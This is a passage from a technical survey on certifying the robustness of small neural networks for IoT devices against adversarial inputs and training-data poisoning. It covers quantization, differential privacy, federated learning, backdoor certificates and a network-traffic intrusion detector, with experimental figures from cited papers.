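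The Boundary Attack offers some support for a real benefit. Its largest change to a colour value was typically 0.08 on the 8-bit network and 0.01 on the float32 network, with colours scaled from 0 to 1. Costa and Pinto take such differences as evidence that quantization moves inputs farther from the decision boundary. But an attack only finds an upper limit on that distance, and rounding may also have made this search less efficient. When the attacker used a copy and limited changes to 8/255 for both networks, the 8-bit network lost slightly more accuracy, though with 1,000 test images the difference could be chance.

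Huckelberry and colleagues' attack works nearly as well in float32, so their figures don't support their conclusion that it exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. The figures do show that a developer should test a quantized network with attacks that don't depend on its scores. A single type of attack isn't enough, because on the person detector the Boundary Attack and GeoDA had no effect in either format, while the copy-based attacks removed 10 to 13 points in both.

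Exact verification doesn't show a general benefit from fewer bits either. Zhang and colleagues used QVIP to find the largest limit at which each digit image was robust. The average was nine steps for a 6-bit network and five for a 4-bit version of the same design, although QVIP finished only 68 and 59 of the 100 images, respectively. They accounted for quantization during training, whereas Costa and Pinto quantized their networks afterward, and the two studies cover different numbers of bits. A developer can't determine from either result whether a particular 8-bit network is robust.

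## Why differential privacy does not certify robustness

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record in its training data. A doorbell maker might use it when training a person detector on recordings from customers' homes. The resulting model can still be as vulnerable to adversarial inputs as any other, so its robustness needs a separate proof. Differential privacy is easy to confuse with a robustness certificate because both are mathematical guarantees with a parameter that most papers call ε, and developers usually obtain differential privacy by adding noise.

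### Private training

Let M be a training procedure and M(D) the model it produces from the data set D. Training is random, so the same data can give different models. M is (ε_DP, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^(ε_DP) · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Suppose someone has the finished detector and wants to know whether the maker trained it on a recording from a particular home. With ε_DP = 0.5 and δ = 0, no outcome of training is more than e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely with the recording as without it, so the model is only weak evidence either way. With ε_DP = 3, the limit rises to about 20 times. The parameter δ, often 0.00001, allows a small probability that this limit fails.

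The standard method for neural networks is DP-SGD, a private form of stochastic gradient descent. Google and Meta have both used it, according to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026). Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of B examples and compute the gradient of the loss for each example separately.
2. Clip the gradients, which means shortening any gradient longer than a bound C to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
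3. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ·C to every coordinate.
4. Divide by B and update the weights.

Clipping limits how far one example can move the model, and the noise hides what influence remains. Each step adds to the privacy loss, and an accounting method calculates the total, expressed as ε_DP and δ, from the number of steps, the batch size and the noise level ρ. The learning rate doesn't affect the total. Neither does the clipping bound C, because the noise grows in proportion to it.

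All this noise enters during training. The device receives fixed weights and runs the model once per input, so private training doesn't increase the time or energy each prediction takes. It also leaves no randomness in the prediction that could support a certificate.

| | Differential privacy | Robustness certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One training record | The input, by up to ε |
| What stays fixed | The other records and the training procedure | The finished model |
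| What the proof limits | The change in the probability of each possible model | The change in the model's decision, which must be none |
| Stronger guarantee | Smaller ε_DP | Larger ε |

Limiting each training record's influence also limits what poisoned records can do. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses this to certify models against backdoors.

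### Neither guarantee implies the other

Consider a training procedure that ignores its data and always returns the model

F(x) = sign(sin(1000·x))

for a single input x. The data have no effect on the outcome, so the procedure is private with ε_DP = 0 and δ = 0, the strongest guarantee possible. But sin(1000·x) changes sign at every multiple of π/1000, or about 0.0031. Every input therefore lies within about 0.0016 of a change of class, and no sound method could certify any input at a limit of 0.002.

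No formula can therefore turn ε_DP and δ into a certified radius, however small. Suppose a formula gave some radius r for every model with ε_DP = 0 and δ = 0. Replacing 1000 with a number greater than π/(2r) would leave the procedure just as private but put every input less than r from a change of class.

An accurate, differentially private classifier can still lack robustness. If we take such a classifier for one sensor reading between 0 and 1, and reverse its answer whenever the reading is within 0.000001 of a multiple of 0.001, the model stays exactly as private as before because the alteration doesn't use the training data. If the readings are evenly spread, the alteration affects only 0.2% of them, but it leaves every reading within 0.0005 of a change of class.

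A robust model can also fail to be private. Suppose a machine monitor reads one temperature, scaled from 0 to 1, and training puts the threshold halfway between the highest "normal" reading, 0.3, and the lowest "fault" reading, 0.7. The threshold is 0.5, so every training reading keeps its class under any change smaller than 0.2. If the next fault reading is 0.8, removing the record at 0.7 moves the threshold to 0.55. Anyone who knows the other records can therefore tell from the threshold whether that record was in the data. Training here satisfies differential privacy only with δ = 1, which guarantees no privacy.

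Real defences can have a similar effect. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) describes an experiment in which six common defences against adversarial examples all made it easier for an attacker to work out whether a given record was in the training data.

### Attacks on privately trained networks

These examples show what the definitions allow, but not how networks trained with DP-SGD usually behave. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained the same small network on handwritten digits with and without DP-SGD. The private version had ε_DP below 5. They attacked both versions with 40 steps of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the loss.

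| ℓ∞ limit | Ordinary training | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| 0.1 | 80.4% | 60.9% |
| 0.2 | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The private network started 2.6 points behind and fell nearly 20 points behind at a limit of 0.1. Its decision boundary was also about 15% closer to the average test image, according to an estimate that treats the network as locally linear.

The private network also did much worse under everyday disturbances. Simulated fog lowered accuracy to 91.6% for the ordinary network and 27.0% for the private one. Averaged over all the disturbances tested, accuracy was 90.7% for the ordinary network and 74.7% for the private one. An outdoor sensor is likely to be exposed to fog long before it is attacked, so this loss may matter more to a developer than the first one.

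Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) repeated the comparison with more settings and attacks in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*. They trained two small networks to classify digits, one based on LeNet and one of their own design. The table gives the success rate of the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted class, when the change to the image has an ℓ2 size of at most 1. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, and the table gives the ℓ2 size it needed to fool the network on every image.

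| Training | LeNet: success rate | LeNet: change needed | Own design: success rate | Own design: change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5% | 1.21 | 19.1% | 1.20 |
| C = 1, ρ = 1.3 | 38.5% | 1.06 | 21.6% | 1.37 |
| C = 10, no noise | 41.2% | 1.12 | 17.0% | 1.38 |
| C = 10, ρ = 1.3 | 57.2% | 0.83 | 86.9% | 0.45 |
| C = 10, ρ = 2 | 65.2% | 0.63 | 98.3% | 0.29 |
| C = 10, ρ = 3 | 91.5% | 0.15 | 93.6% | 0.50 |

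The two settings with ρ = 1.3 have the same privacy guarantee, because the privacy accounting doesn't depend on C. Yet on the second network the Boundary Attack succeeded on 21.6% of images with one setting and on 86.9% with the other. So even among ordinary networks trained on real data, we can infer very little about robustness from the privacy budget.

### How private training can hide fragility

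Some private networks seemed to resist attack unusually well. Tursynbek and colleagues found that with a large clipping bound, accuracy stopped falling as a simple gradient attack grew stronger, and they suggested that privacy and robustness might sometimes go together. Boenisch and colleagues saw a similar plateau on their own network design with C = 10 and ρ = 2 or 3, where projected gradient descent stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached a 100% success rate.

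The table shows that these networks were in fact among the most fragile. The Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, succeeded on more than 90% of images. Boenisch and colleagues explain the difference by gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless to an attacker while its adversarial examples remain. Most gradients inside their masked networks were zero, and the rest were extremely large. Quantization had a similar effect on the score-based attacks in the previous section.

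They also chose settings that produce masking on purpose. With C = 5 and ρ = 2, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a larger change than on the ordinary network, 1.34 instead of 1.20, which looks like an improvement. But the Boundary Attack succeeded on 95.3% of images, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary network. (Cresswell's review gives these two percentages as success rates for membership inference, an attack on the privacy of training data, but they measure adversarial examples.)

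### Private networks that resist attack

Private networks can also be genuinely harder to attack. In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2022) took a large network already trained on ImageNet photographs and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10, with ε_DP = 2 and a range of learning rates. The table gives accuracy with no attack and under projected gradient descent at an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255.

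| Training | Learning rate | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 1/64 | 89.5% | 81.0% |
| DP-SGD | 1/8 | 92.5% | 72.8% |
| DP-SGD | 1/2 | 92.7% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary | 1/16 | 94.3% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary | 1/2 | 94.6% | 55.9% |

The best private network was slightly more robust than the best ordinary one. The gap was larger at a perturbation of 4/255, where accuracy under attack was 68.9% for a private network and 53.6% for an ordinary one, both tuned for robustness. But a developer who picked the learning rate by clean accuracy would have chosen 1/2. Compared with 1/64, that rate raises clean accuracy by about 3 points and lowers accuracy under attack by 54 points, while the privacy guarantee stays the same.

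All the attacks in these tests use gradients, so gradient masking could have made the private networks look more robust than they were. It probably didn't, because their accuracy kept falling as the perturbation limit grew, reaching 1.2% at 16/255. An attack that uses only predicted classes would still have been a useful check.

Adversarial training helped more than privacy did. At a perturbation size of 4/255, an ordinary network trained on adversarial examples kept 83.1% accuracy, and a private one trained the same way kept 75.6%. Bu and Zhang also trained every layer of a ResNet-18 to recognise smiling faces, without tuning it for robustness. At 2/255, the private versions classified between 0.5% and 1.3% of images correctly, and the ordinary version classified 1.2% correctly.

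### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how much noise reaches the weights. Boenisch and colleagues used a batch size of 250 and a learning rate of 0.05, so with C = 10 and ρ = 2, the noise in one step moves a typical weight by 0.05 × 20/250 = 0.004. The total movement from random noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so over 12,000 steps, noise alone would move the weight by about 0.44 if nothing counteracted it. That is a large change for one weight in a network with hundreds of inputs per unit. With C = 1, the change would be 0.044. Clipping at 10 without noise did little harm, which also suggests that noise is the main cause.

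Bu and Zhang therefore recommend using a very small clipping bound, then tuning the learning rate based on both clean accuracy and performance under attack. Pretraining helps because the noise then disturbs only the last layer, and the earlier layers keep the features they learned from public images. The digit networks were not pretrained, so noise reached every layer.

Clipping itself can increase or decrease robustness. Bu and Zhang analyse a linear classifier with two classes, one more spread out than the other, where training adjusts only the threshold. In ordinary training, the spread-out class has more badly misplaced examples, and their large gradients pull the threshold towards the position with the best clean accuracy. Small clipping bounds make every example pull equally, so the threshold settles elsewhere. Bu and Zhang prove that, for some attack strength, this new threshold can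 give the highest accuracy under attack of any linear classifier.

A network trained with differential privacy can look more robust on average even though some of its inputs are very easy to attack. In *Augment then Smooth*, Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023) measured how sharply the loss responds to small changes in each digit image. For most images, a DP-SGD network was less sensitive than an ordinary one, but a minority had very large gradients. They attribute this to clipping, which stops rare, difficult examples from dominating a batch, so the network never learns them well.

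Later theory hasn't settled the matter. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives a bound on these networks' loss under attack and concludes that privacy noise can make them easier to attack. The result depends on assumptions about the data and covers networks that learn their own features, so it doesn't contradict Bu and Zhang's results with pretrained ones.

*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) reports a much closer link between privacy and fragility for a different group of defences. These make it harder to reconstruct people's faces from a face-recognition network, but give no differential privacy guarantee. Across several of them, the amount an attacker could reconstruct rose almost perfectly linearly with the network's accuracy on adversarial examples. Each percentage point reduction in leakage was associated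 with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of that accuracy, depending on the size of the adversarial attack.

To test the cause, researchers trained networks to rely on patterns that predict the class but that tiny input changes can destroy. The success rate of reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%. A face-recognition lock with this defence would leak less about its users but be easier to fool, so a developer who adds such a defence should repeat every robustness test.

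Even the favourable results come from attacks, so none of them is a certificate.

### PixelDP

The mathematics of differential privacy can produce a robustness certificate if noise is added at prediction time instead of during training. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats the input image as the database and each pixel as a record. Its method, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or just after the first layer, runs the network many times and averages the class scores. The privacy guarantee then limits how much the expected scores can differ between two similar images, as a robustness certificate requires.

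Let L be the largest attack the noise is designed for, p_A the average score of the leading class A at the input x, and p_B that of its strongest competitor B. Scores lie between 0 and 1. For any attacked input x′ within L of x, differential privacy gives two bounds:

score of A at x′ ≥ (p_A − δ)/e^(ε_DP)

score of B at x′ ≤ e^(ε_DP)·p_B + δ

A still wins if its lower bound exceeds B's upper bound. Multiplying both sides by e^(ε_DP) and moving δ to the right gives the condition

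p_A > e^(2ε_DP)·p_B + (1 + e^(ε_DP))·δ

If ε_DP = 0.5, δ = 0.05, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the right side is 2.718 × 0.1 + 2.649 × 0.05 = 0.27 + 0.13 = 0.40. Since 0.8 is greater than 0.40, the input is robust. Under any attack within L, the score of A is at least 0.45 and the score of B is at most 0.21.

The condition already accounts for δ = 0.05, so with exact averages the certificate would always hold, not just 95% of the time. Error can come only from estimating the averages with a limited number of noisy runs. With ten classes and an error rate of 0.001, the bound that Lecuyer and colleagues use puts every estimated average within 0.10 of its exact value after 500 runs. In the worst case, p_A is then 0.70 and p_B is 0.20, which raises the right side to 0.68, so the input still passes. On the microcontrollers in the opening section, 500 runs would take about 18 seconds to 2 minutes.

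The size of the attack depends on the noise. For Gaussian noise on the image and ε_DP up to 1, the standard deviation must be

σ = √(2·ln(1.25/δ))·L/ε_DP

With σ = 0.25, the example above certifies an ℓ2 limit of 0.049. Choosing ε_DP and δ to suit these scores raises the limit to about 0.09. If the scores are vote shares, the later formula of Cohen and colleagues gives 0.21 for the same p_A, more than twice as much. Developers have little reason to use PixelDP's Gaussian bound today.

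If the noise is added after the first layer, the device computes that layer only once and repeats the rest. The noise must then be scaled by the layer's norm, and training must keep that norm fixed, or the network could learn large weights that drown out the noise. Lecuyer and colleagues also put a small noisy network in front of an existing large one, which let them certify an ImageNet classifier for the first time. They certified 60% of test images at an ℓ2 limit of 0.1 on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and lost about 9 points of clean accuracy. Their bounds for ℓ∞ attacks were too loose to be practical.

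PixelDP doesn't protect the training data. Its ε_DP describes changes to pixels, not to training records, and Lecuyer and colleagues call these two uses of differential privacy completely different. A product description that mentions "differential privacy" could refer to either. A buyer can find out which by asking whether the developer adds noise to gradients during training or the device adds noise to each input.

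### DP-CERT

A developer who needs both guarantees can train privately and then smooth the result. Smoothing uses no training data, so it costs no additional privacy. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) combined private training with a PixelDP check on each prediction, but such early methods needed complicated training schemes. Wu and colleagues' method, DP-CERT, makes one small change to DP-SGD. In its simplest form it works as follows:

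1. For each training image, make a few copies with Gaussian noise.
2. Average the gradients of the original and its copies.
3. Clip the average, add the privacy noise and update the weights, as in DP-SGD.
4. After training, use ordinary randomized smoothing to classify and certify inputs.

If the developer averages the gradients from an image and its noisy copies, then clips the average to length C, the image contributes at most C and the privacy accounting stays the same. If the developer clipped each gradient separately, an image with three noisy copies could contribute four gradients of length C, so one person's record could move the model four times as far.

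Wu and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images of digits and clothing, and fine-tuned a small pretrained network on CIFAR-10. All the differentially private networks have ε_DP = 3 and δ = 0.00001. The table gives clean accuracy without smoothing and certified accuracy with smoothing at σ = 0.25 and an ℓ2 limit of 0.25.

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
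| MNIST digits | Ordinary | 99.1% | 83.6% |
| | DP-SGD | 98.1% | 88.3% |
| | DP-CERT | 98.1% | 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Ordinary | 89.3% | 55.5% |
| | DP-SGD | 85.9% | 53.2% |
| | DP-CERT | 84.8% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Ordinary | 94.8% | 9.5% |
| | DP-SGD | 89.7% | 3.3% |
| | DP-CERT | 87.6% | 41.8% |

Private training alone has no consistent effect on certified accuracy, raising it slightly on digits and lowering it slightly on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the DP-SGD network classifies nearly 90% of images correctly, but only 3.3% have a certificate, fewer than a model that returned the same class for every image would get. Training on noisy copies raises certified accuracy by stabilising the votes, which smoothing then uses to prove robustness.

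More elaborate versions of DP-CERT improve little on the basic method. Replacing the noisy copies with adversarial examples raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.8% to 44.3%, but it made training much slower and gave worse results at larger values of σ. Wu and colleagues recommend plain noisy copies for networks trained from scratch, and as few of them as possible, because extra copies slow training without improving the certificates.

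On the device, DP-CERT needs as many runs per input as any other smoothed classifier. If the device runs the network only once per input, the privacy guarantee still holds, but there are no robustness certificates.

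## Why federated learning does not certify robustness

Federated learning trains one model on many devices without collecting their data. A doorbell maker could use it to improve a person detector while every recording stays in the customer's home. Like differential privacy, it protects training data but gives no guarantee about altered inputs. It can help an attacker, because every participating device holds a copy of the model.

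### Federated averaging

The most common procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg. One round works as follows:

1. The server picks some of the devices and sends them the current weights.
2. Each of these devices trains the model on its own data for a number of steps.
3. Each device sends back an update, which is its new weights minus the ones it received.
4. The server averages the updates, usually counting devices with more data more heavily, and adds the result to the current weights.

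Suppose a weight is 0.50 and three devices with equal amounts of data send updates of +0.06, +0.03 and −0.03. The average is +0.02, so the new weight is 0.52.

The raw data never leave the devices, but the model updates can reveal them. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) describes updates as free of personal information but also lists attacks that recover data from gradients. The simplest case is one training step on a single reading x, with a model that computes the score w·x + b. The update to w equals the update to b multiplied by x. If the three weights change by (−0.10, −0.08, −0.14) and b changes by −0.20, dividing each weight's change by b's change gives the reading (0.50, 0.40, 0.70). Larger batches and more steps make recovery harder. Developers who need a privacy guarantee add differential privacy, or encryption that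 lets the server see only the sum of the updates.

### Averaging weights does not bound the margin

Federated averaging changes where training happens but not its goal. If every device takes one step per round on all its data, the weighted average of the updates equals the step a central server would take on the pooled data. The final model is then the same as a centrally trained one and has the same adversarial examples. Taking several steps between averages gives a somewhat different model, but the loss still depends only on the training inputs, not on nearby inputs.

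Averaging doesn't even preserve robustness that the devices' own models have. Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and margin

m = 0.1 + v·ReLU(w·x)

One device learns v = −2 and w = 0, and another learns v = 0 and w = 2. Both margins are 0.1 for every x, so both decisions are robust at any limit. Averaging the weights gives v = −1 and w = 1, so m = 0.1 − ReLU(x). The margin is still 0.1 at x = 0, but it is −0.1 at x = 0.2. Real devices start each round from the same weights, so their models differ less than these two, but the procedure does not rule the problem out. Models without hidden layers are an exception because their margin is linear in the weights. If every device's model keeps its class throughout a region, the average does too.

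### Attacks from inside the federation

The attacker in the opening section needed 50,000 queries and several hours with a device to train a copy of the device's model. A participant in federated averaging receives the exact weights from the server, so anyone who controls one device can compute adversarial inputs on that device and use them against all the others.

*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect with 40 simulated devices that held different mixtures of CIFAR-10 photographs. The insider attacked with projected gradient descent on its own model. The outsider used a model trained separately by federated averaging from a different random seed. The table gives the accuracy of the other devices' models.

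| Training | Clean | Attack by an insider | Attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Federated averaging, adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Each device alone | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| pFedDef | 66% | 48% | 62% |

Without a defence, both attackers fool the shared model almost every time, so access to the weights makes little difference. After adversarial training, accuracy is 77% against the outsider but 30% against the insider, who has the weights. A developer who tested only with outside attacks would overestimate the model's accuracy against an insider by 47 percentage points. The gap is wider on a news-classification task, where accuracy is 61% against the outsider and 0% against the insider.

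These attacks were large. With colours scaled from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 limit of 4.5 allows every colour value to change by about 21/255. Smaller attacks would probably do less damage.

Training each device alone stops attacks from transferring, but the resulting model is only 38% accurate. FedEM is a compromise in which devices jointly train several models, here three, and each device mixes them to suit its own data, so an insider's mixture differs from its victim's. pFedDef adds adversarial training to FedEM, and devices with spare capacity can generate extra adversarial images to compensate for devices that can't generate any. pFedDef keeps the most accuracy against insiders, but its three models need three times the storage and network traffic of one. It was also tested only against gradient-based attacks, so the results do not certify robustness.

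Attackers can also get insider access to a centrally trained model. If the maker ships the same weights in every doorbell, anyone who reads them out of one device can attack the rest. Federation makes this easier because the training software must be able to read and change the weights, so the maker can't lock them in protected memory. A certificate covers every input change up to ε, whether or not the attacker knows the weights.

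### Smoothing a federated model

Federated models can be certified, because the theorem behind randomized smoothing applies to any base classifier, however it was trained. In *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) split CIFAR-10 evenly among simulated devices and trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, over 45 rounds of federated averaging. They certified it with the usual 100,000 noisy copies per image.

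The certificates cover rotations and shifts of the image as well as changes to pixel values. For rotations, the device adds random noise to the angle. If it draws angles uniformly from −σ to σ, the certified rotation is σ·(p_A − p_B), where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the two leading classes. With σ = 10° and shares of 95% and 5%, the certificate covers rotations of up to 9°. It applies to a digital rotation of the stored image and doesn't exactly cover a tilted camera, because tilting also brings new scenery into the corners.

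For rotations, the benefit of federation depended on how much data each device had. With four devices, each holding 12,500 training images, purely local training could be enough for an accurate and robust model. With 10 or 20 devices, holding 5,000 or 2,500 images each, federated training improved robustness by more than 20%. A model trained on more images classifies more of the noisy copies correctly. The certificate still comes entirely from the votes, and federation only changes how many votes the leading class gets.

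Alfarra and colleagues also tested personalization, in which each device trains the finished global model a little further on its own data. Personalization made little difference when the federated training had already used randomly rotated images. When the federated training had used only clean images, personalizing with noisy or transformed images greatly increased certified accuracy. With 10 devices and little noise, this also worked much better than robust training on local data alone. With more noise, the two methods performed similarly, but the personalized models again did better with 100 devices, which had only 500 images each. In another experiment, the devices kept their models close to the shared average throughout training, and the models that stayed closest were the most robust to rotations and shifts.

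The even split makes these results hard to apply to homes or factories, where one device may see mostly cars and another mostly people. Alfarra and colleagues left uneven data splits for future work.

Personalization also makes offline certification harder. A maker can certify one global model on a workstation before shipping it, but every personalized model is a different function and needs its own certificates. The maker would have to collect each device's weights or let each device certify itself, which would take 100,000 passes per image with Alfarra and colleagues' procedure. Continued federated training causes a similar problem because every round changes the weights, so the old certificates no longer apply.

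### What certified training would require of each device

Federated averaging works with any loss, so devices can also train for certification. Training for smoothing needs the least extra work, because the device only adds random noise to each image before the usual training step. The interval-bound loss needs more computation and memory in every step. The server then has to verify the averaged model, because averaging can destroy robustness that every local model had, as the example with one hidden unit showed.

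Neither method increases network traffic, which depends on the number of weights. The 85,000-weight CIFAR-10 network from the section on certified training takes 340 kilobytes in 32-bit floating point. A device that takes part in all 45 rounds would send and receive about 31 megabytes in total. For a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, the total would be about 4 gigabytes.

### Poisoning certificates

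Poisoning attacks change the training data or the updates. One common type is the backdoor attack, which trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular pattern, such as a small triangle in one corner. Certificates against poisoning exist, but they prove a different statement. Write F_D for the model that training produces from the data D. The two kinds of certificate state:

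Poisoning: F_D′(x) = F_D(x) for every permitted change from D to D′

Evasion: F_D(x′) = F_D(x) for every x′ within ε of x

A poisoning certificate compares the poisoned model with the clean model on the same input x. If someone alters the input, the certificate can show only that the poisoned model gives the altered input the same answer as the clean model would. That answer may be wrong, because the clean model has adversarial examples too.

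A paper's title may not show whether its certificate covers poisoning during training or altered inputs to the finished model. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, by Taheri and Zamani, certifies that the final weights stay within a safe set if the amount of poisoning is limited. The certificate doesn't cover altered inputs.

### Group privacy and the number of malicious devices

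Differential privacy can provide poisoning certificates because, with δ = 0, changing one training record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^(ε_DP). For ten changed records, the factor compounds to e^(10·ε_DP). With ε_DP = 1, that is about 22,000, which allows a very unlikely outcome to become nearly certain. A nonzero δ also grows, here by a factor of about 12,800, so a δ of 0.00001 becomes 0.13. A privacy budget of 1 is fairly strict, yet it guarantees almost no protection against ten poisoned records. With ε_DP = 0.1, the factor for ten records would be only 2.7.

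A malicious device can poison all its records at once or send an invented update. User-level privacy covers both attacks by counting a whole device as one change. The server clips each update and adds noise to the sum, as DP-SGD does with gradients. An attacker who multiplies an update by 50 therefore gains no extra influence, provided the server is honest.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turn this guarantee into a certificate. Let p_A and p_B be the average scores of the two leading classes over many repetitions of the random training procedure. The condition for one malicious device is the PixelDP inequality from the previous section, with training runs in place of noisy copies of the input. Extending it to k devices by group privacy and solving for k shows that the prediction stays the same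 for every k below

K = (1/(2·ε_DP))·ln[(p_A·(e^(ε_DP) − 1) + δ)/(p_B·(e^(ε_DP) − 1) + δ)]

The experiment involved telling the digits 0 and 1 apart, with 200 devices and δ = 0.0029. The best budget, ε_DP = 0.63, certified some test images against about four malicious devices and left 97% clean accuracy. The formula leaves little room for improvement, since K is only 4.5 even with perfect scores of 1 and 0. With scores of 0.97 and 0.03, K drops to 2.7, which covers two malicious devices out of 200.

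These figures come from averages over 1,000 trained models and don't allow for sampling error. Allowing for it at a rate of 0.001 would lower the best possible K from 4.5 to about 2.2. Xie and colleagues describe such a correction, but their main results don't include it.

Stronger privacy doesn't always help. A smaller ε_DP raises K for given scores, but the extra noise also brings the scores closer together, which lowers K. For the harder task of telling aeroplanes from birds, the best ε_DP was 0.15. The certificates covered fewer malicious devices when the data was distributed more unevenly across devices.

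The certificate also applies only to the average over training runs, just as a smoothing certificate applies only to the vote, so it doesn't cover a device that runs one model. Averaging 1,000 models of 85 kilobytes each would take 85 megabytes of storage, and releasing them all would raise the total privacy budget from 0.63 to as much as 630, which is too high to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

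A limit of four attackers is also hard to justify for IoT devices. Doorbells of the same type run the same firmware, so a flaw that lets someone take over five of them may let that person take over thousands.

### CRFL

An earlier method certifies the votes of noisy copies of the weights and needs only one training run. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, change federated averaging in three places:

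1. After each round, the server shrinks the weights if their overall length exceeds a set bound.
2. It adds Gaussian noise to the weights before the next round, except after the last one.
3. To classify an input, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final weights and takes a vote.

The certificate gives an ℓ2 radius, and the decision stays the same if the attackers changed each poisoned training record by less than that radius. By default, the experiments have one attacker, attacking in a single round, among 20 devices, or among 50 for a larger set of handwritten characters.

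With the default settings for digits and vote shares of 70% and 10%, the formula gives a radius of about 1.3. Those settings assume one attacker who poisons 5% of its records and multiplies its update by ten. The radius drops to about 0.32 with four such attackers, and to about 0.13 if a single attacker multiplies its update by 100. The certifier therefore has to assume values that the attacker chooses. User-level privacy avoids this problem because the server limits each update separately.

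The proof also requires a convex loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks. Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. The constant they use assumes that each poisoned record keeps its label, but backdoor attackers normally change it.

In theory, honest training after the attack should increase the radius, because each round's noise partly hides the difference between the poisoned and clean weights. The experiments showed no such increase because the noise was too small. In the attack round, the bound on the weights is 300 times the noise level, and at that ratio the theoretical improvement per round is negligible. Xie and colleagues instead attribute the lack of increase to numerical problems.

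More noise would help, but it makes the model less accurate. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports that, against a stronger backdoor attack, enough noise to stop the attack in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy on its main task by nearly half.

CRFL adds noise to the weights and leaves the input alone, so it gives no evasion certificate.

### Certificates that cover both kinds of attack

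Computing an evasion certificate and a poisoning certificate separately does not guarantee robustness to both attacks at once. Suppose an attacker has poisoned the training data, changing it from D to D′, and altered the input from x to x′. The device has only the poisoned model F_D′ and the altered input x′. The evasion certificate shows that F_D′(x′) = F_D′(x), and the poisoning certificate shows that F_D′(x′) = F_D(x′). Even together, they do not show that the device's answer equals F_D(x), the clean model's answer to the clean input.

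*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* proves the joint statement. One of its designs divides the training records into, say, 100 groups and trains a separate model on each, so a changed record can affect only one model. To classify an input, the device repeatedly runs a randomly chosen model on a fresh noisy copy of the input, then counts the votes.

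Suppose class A gets 95% of the votes and an attacker has changed ten training records. In the worst case, ten models that always voted for A now never do. A then has 85 percentage points left, all from the other 90 models, which is 94.4% of their votes. If the attacker also alters the input by an ℓ2 distance r, the smoothing argument shows that A keeps at least this share of all the votes:

0.9·Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.944) − r/σ)

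With σ = 0.25, this stays above one half up to r = 0.36. With clean training data the limit would be 0.41, and with 40 changed records it would be 0.10.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) also treats training and prediction as one procedure and adds randomness to both the training data and the test input. The other main design combines DP-SGD with input noise, and certifying it requires training many models. The experiments use centralized training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the results don't directly apply to federations with malicious devices.

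The design with 100 groups has to store all 100 models on the device, which takes 8.5 megabytes at 85 kilobytes each. That fits easily on a Raspberry Pi but is too much for most microcontrollers. Each decision also takes as many passes as ordinary smoothing.

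## Choosing a method and checking a certificate, with a traffic detector as example

An intrusion detector on a home gateway watches the traffic of doorbells, cameras and thermostats. It classifies each network flow, meaning the packets of one connection, as "benign" or "malicious". If someone takes over a camera and uses it to attack a website, the detector should flag the camera's flows. The attacker can respond by altering those flows until they look benign. To get a certificate against such changes, the developer has to state exactly what the attacker can change before choosing a method.

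### What an attacker can change in a flow

Most detectors read a list of features computed from the packets. Zakariyya, Kalutarage and Al-Kadri (2022), in *Robust, Effective and Resource Efficient Deep Neural Network for Intrusion Detection*, use traffic from commercial IoT devices with 115 features per record. A small detector might use four, each scaled from 0 to 1:

| Feature | Full scale | What the attacker can add | Scaled limit |
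|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing bytes | 100 kB | 10 kB of padding | 0.10 |
| Outgoing packets | 200 | 10 dummy packets | 0.05 |
| Duration | 60 s | 18 s of delay | 0.30 |
| Bytes received | 1 MB | Nothing | 0 |

The attacker can add bytes, packets and delay but can't remove the packets that carry out the attack. If b_i is the limit for feature i, the property to prove is

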